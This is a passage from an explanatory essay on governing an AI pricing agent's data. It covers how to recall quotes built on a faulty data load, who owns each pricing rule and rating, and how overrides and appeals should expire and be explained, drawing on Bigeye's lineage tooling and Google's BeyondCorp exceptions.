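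Suppose the query returns 600 quotes that used the load directly and 40 that used a discount table computed from it. The team recalculates all 640 with the right prices, and only 50 change. Customers have accepted 15 of those, so the company withdraws the other 35 and decides case by case whether to honour the 15. If any irreversible actions are still pending, such as a payment scheduled for the evening, the company should deal with those first.

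The list will be incomplete if an agent copied a price into an email or its memory without the load's identifier, or if the software missed a link between tables. The team should therefore also search outgoing messages for the affected products.

Bigeye's product links each agent conversation to the data the agent read and flags conversations that used data with an open fault. This narrows the search for affected conversations, but an agent can read a table without acting on it. Bigeye doesn't explain whether the product also flags conversations that took place before the fault was found, which a recall would require.

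### Who owns the rule, the ratings and the appeals

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran want a named owner for every dataset, contract and metric, because without one they drift away from the facts they describe. For the pricing agent, the company could divide the work like this:

| Decision | Owner | Limit on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rule as a whole is worth its cost | Head of sales operations | Can't change a rating |
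| Who may send quotes | Security team | Can't change the data limits |
| Age limits and checks | Pricing team | The independent data team must approve changes |
| Each rating | A named person for each issuer | May issue only the kind of statement assigned to them |
| An appeal about one quote | Duty manager | Can't waive the rule on rights, and must give a reason |
| Suspending the rule in an outage | On-call engineer and duty manager together | The suspension ends after two hours unless they renew it |

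Sales operations is a reasonable overall owner because it bears the cost of both bad quotes and lost sales. A security team would hear mostly about the bad quotes and might make the rule too strict.

Google handles device exceptions in three ways, according to McDonald and Harl. Users can make some themselves, others need approval, and others lower the device's trust level. During the BeyondCorp rollout, each exception for a service also had an owner and an expiry date that software enforced. Overrides of a pricing rule need an enforced expiry date too, or a waiver granted for one morning's problem could still be letting old prices through a year later.

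People can't appeal effectively if they don't know why the rule blocked their quote. As Google's exceptions accumulated, employees found it harder to work out why they had lost access, so the company built a tool that examined a device's history and suggested a repair. A sales representative should likewise see "price is 32 hours old; the feed failed at 02:10", along with the name of the team repairing the feed.

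Appeals can also show that a limit is wrong. If managers override the 24-hour limit 40 times in a month and the price turns out to be right in 38 of those cases, the pricing team should test a longer limit on past quotes, including those that nobody appealed.
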